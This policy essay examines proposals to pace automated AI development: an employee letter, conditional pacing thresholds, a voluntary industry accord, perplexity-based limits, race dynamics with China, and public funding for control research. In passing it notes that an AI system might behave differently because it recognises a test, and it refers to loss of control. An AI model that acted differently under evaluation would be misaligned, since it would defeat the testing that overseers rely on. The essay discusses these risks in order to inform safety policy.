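In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the letter rests on the belief that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, without specifying when to use it, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

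The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank where Fist and Khan work, would make pacing conditional. It proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would push it to shift compute and staff to either safety work or wider use of existing AI. This policy would impose little burden if the danger never appeared. However, control research would get no extra resources until a company crossed a threshold, and by then the most useful time for early work may have passed.

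Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, since for customers this amounts to an agreement to withhold better products. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, provided some of that support. It allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, as thezvi describes, and its terms include internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

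Such standards could use a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggests that developers compare models by how well they predict text, measured by log-perplexity, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct continuation rose from 37% to more than 45%. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits tied to the score until safety tools catch up, but he set no first limit or date.

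Perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable because OpenAI had improved the later stages. A limit on perplexity would have missed almost all of that progress. Companies also split text differently and test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity is more useful for tracking a single developer over time than for setting a common limit on the speed of development.

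As the race models predict, voluntary agreements are weakened because one company's restraint helps its rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to reserve the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei argues that one company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public.

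Anthropic has nonetheless shown some restraint. It delayed the start of its next model's first training stage by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow. By comparison, Glass.ai found 119 people working on safety at Anthropic. There is no evidence yet on whether the reassigned staff will stay in this work once the new model is ready.

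### Opposition, and the argument from China

President Trump has played down the wider worries about AI and warned that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited its decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Meta acted without a rule requiring the delay, but one example doesn't show that every company would do so when a delay was expensive.

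According to thezvi, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, regards safety and alignment as engineering problems that the developers will solve. By that account, he would favour strict caution if they could not, since he is used to products that must work every time. His comparison is reasonable for faults that testing reveals, but an AI system, unlike a chip, might behave differently because it recognises the test. Aircraft are also engineering products, and Amodei takes their mandatory inspection as his model for AI.

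The argument about China deserves the most attention because, if it is right, American restraint would give the lead to developers that the United States cannot regulate. On the simplest calculation, if Chinese developers are six and a half months behind and American developers drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 13 months.

This assumes that Chinese developers would keep their current pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists riding in the shelter of a leader, because they train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and use some American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. In ChinaTalk's example, if American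 companies held each model back for another six months before release, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change.

ChinaTalk concludes that a cut in American compute or automated research would shrink the American lead over China, but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. A pause used to improve security could even widen the lead.

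These are estimates of how foreign companies would respond to something that has not happened, and China could react by spending more. By these estimates, the United States could gain about a year at most by acting alone, while Amodei hopes for a year or two. Anything longer would need an agreement with China. Amodei would also stop shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and block Chinese access to data centres abroad.

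The objection does not apply to some ways of raising the control share. When the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers, as in Gan's main case, every new capability still arrives on its original date, so a foreign rival gains no advantage in frontier capabilities. Customers get less service, however, and some might switch to foreign models.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain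 why he believes safe development is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that some opponents of any slowdown admit there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only if it holds AI development back. If they still rule out restraint, they have no plan for those scenarios. This is a strong argument for preparing the means to slow down, which the employees' letter requested, although it does not establish how likely such scenarios are.

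### Public money for independent research

Rules on companies leave them in charge of the research. A developer under a 25% minimum for control research would still choose which problems to study, and would probably prefer those that also help its products. Public grants can pay for work that no developer has reason to fund, such as year-long studies of whether human reviewers stay attentive, or attempts to show that a popular safety method fails. They can also support critics who do not expect to be hired by the companies they criticise.

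Grants can support the rules by funding tested ways for auditors to verify compute records and by giving assessors experience before anyone relies on their estimates. Anthropic asks governments and industry to ensure independent evaluators have funding and access. It also admits that ideas for coping with a loss of control are less developed than those for biological or cyber risks. Private donors have begun to fund a small part of this work. *AI #189*, by thezvi, reports that the philanthropic fund SFF is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another.

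A tax could raise far more. Gan notes that Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. The world invests roughly $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres. If half of that goes on chips, a worldwide 1% tax on them would raise $5 billion a year, about five times the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety compute. The revenue would grow with the industry, and developers could not reduce it by relabelling their research. A country that imposed the tax alone would collect only part of this revenue and might drive some data centres abroad.

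Governments can also provide compute, or make developers provide it. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet their safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. If Anthropic spends $24 billion a year on compute, 1% of that is $240 million, more than twice the annual budget of the UK's institute. The added compute would let university groups run experiments they cannot now afford.

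Even with money and chips, outside researchers could not study the inside of a frontier model unless its developer agreed. A grant programme could be combined with a legal right for vetted researchers to work on such models in a secure facility, which would protect the developer's secrets better than handing over copies. Researchers would also need the right to publish what they found. Even then, a developer could ignore a method that worked unless a gate or an auditor required its use.
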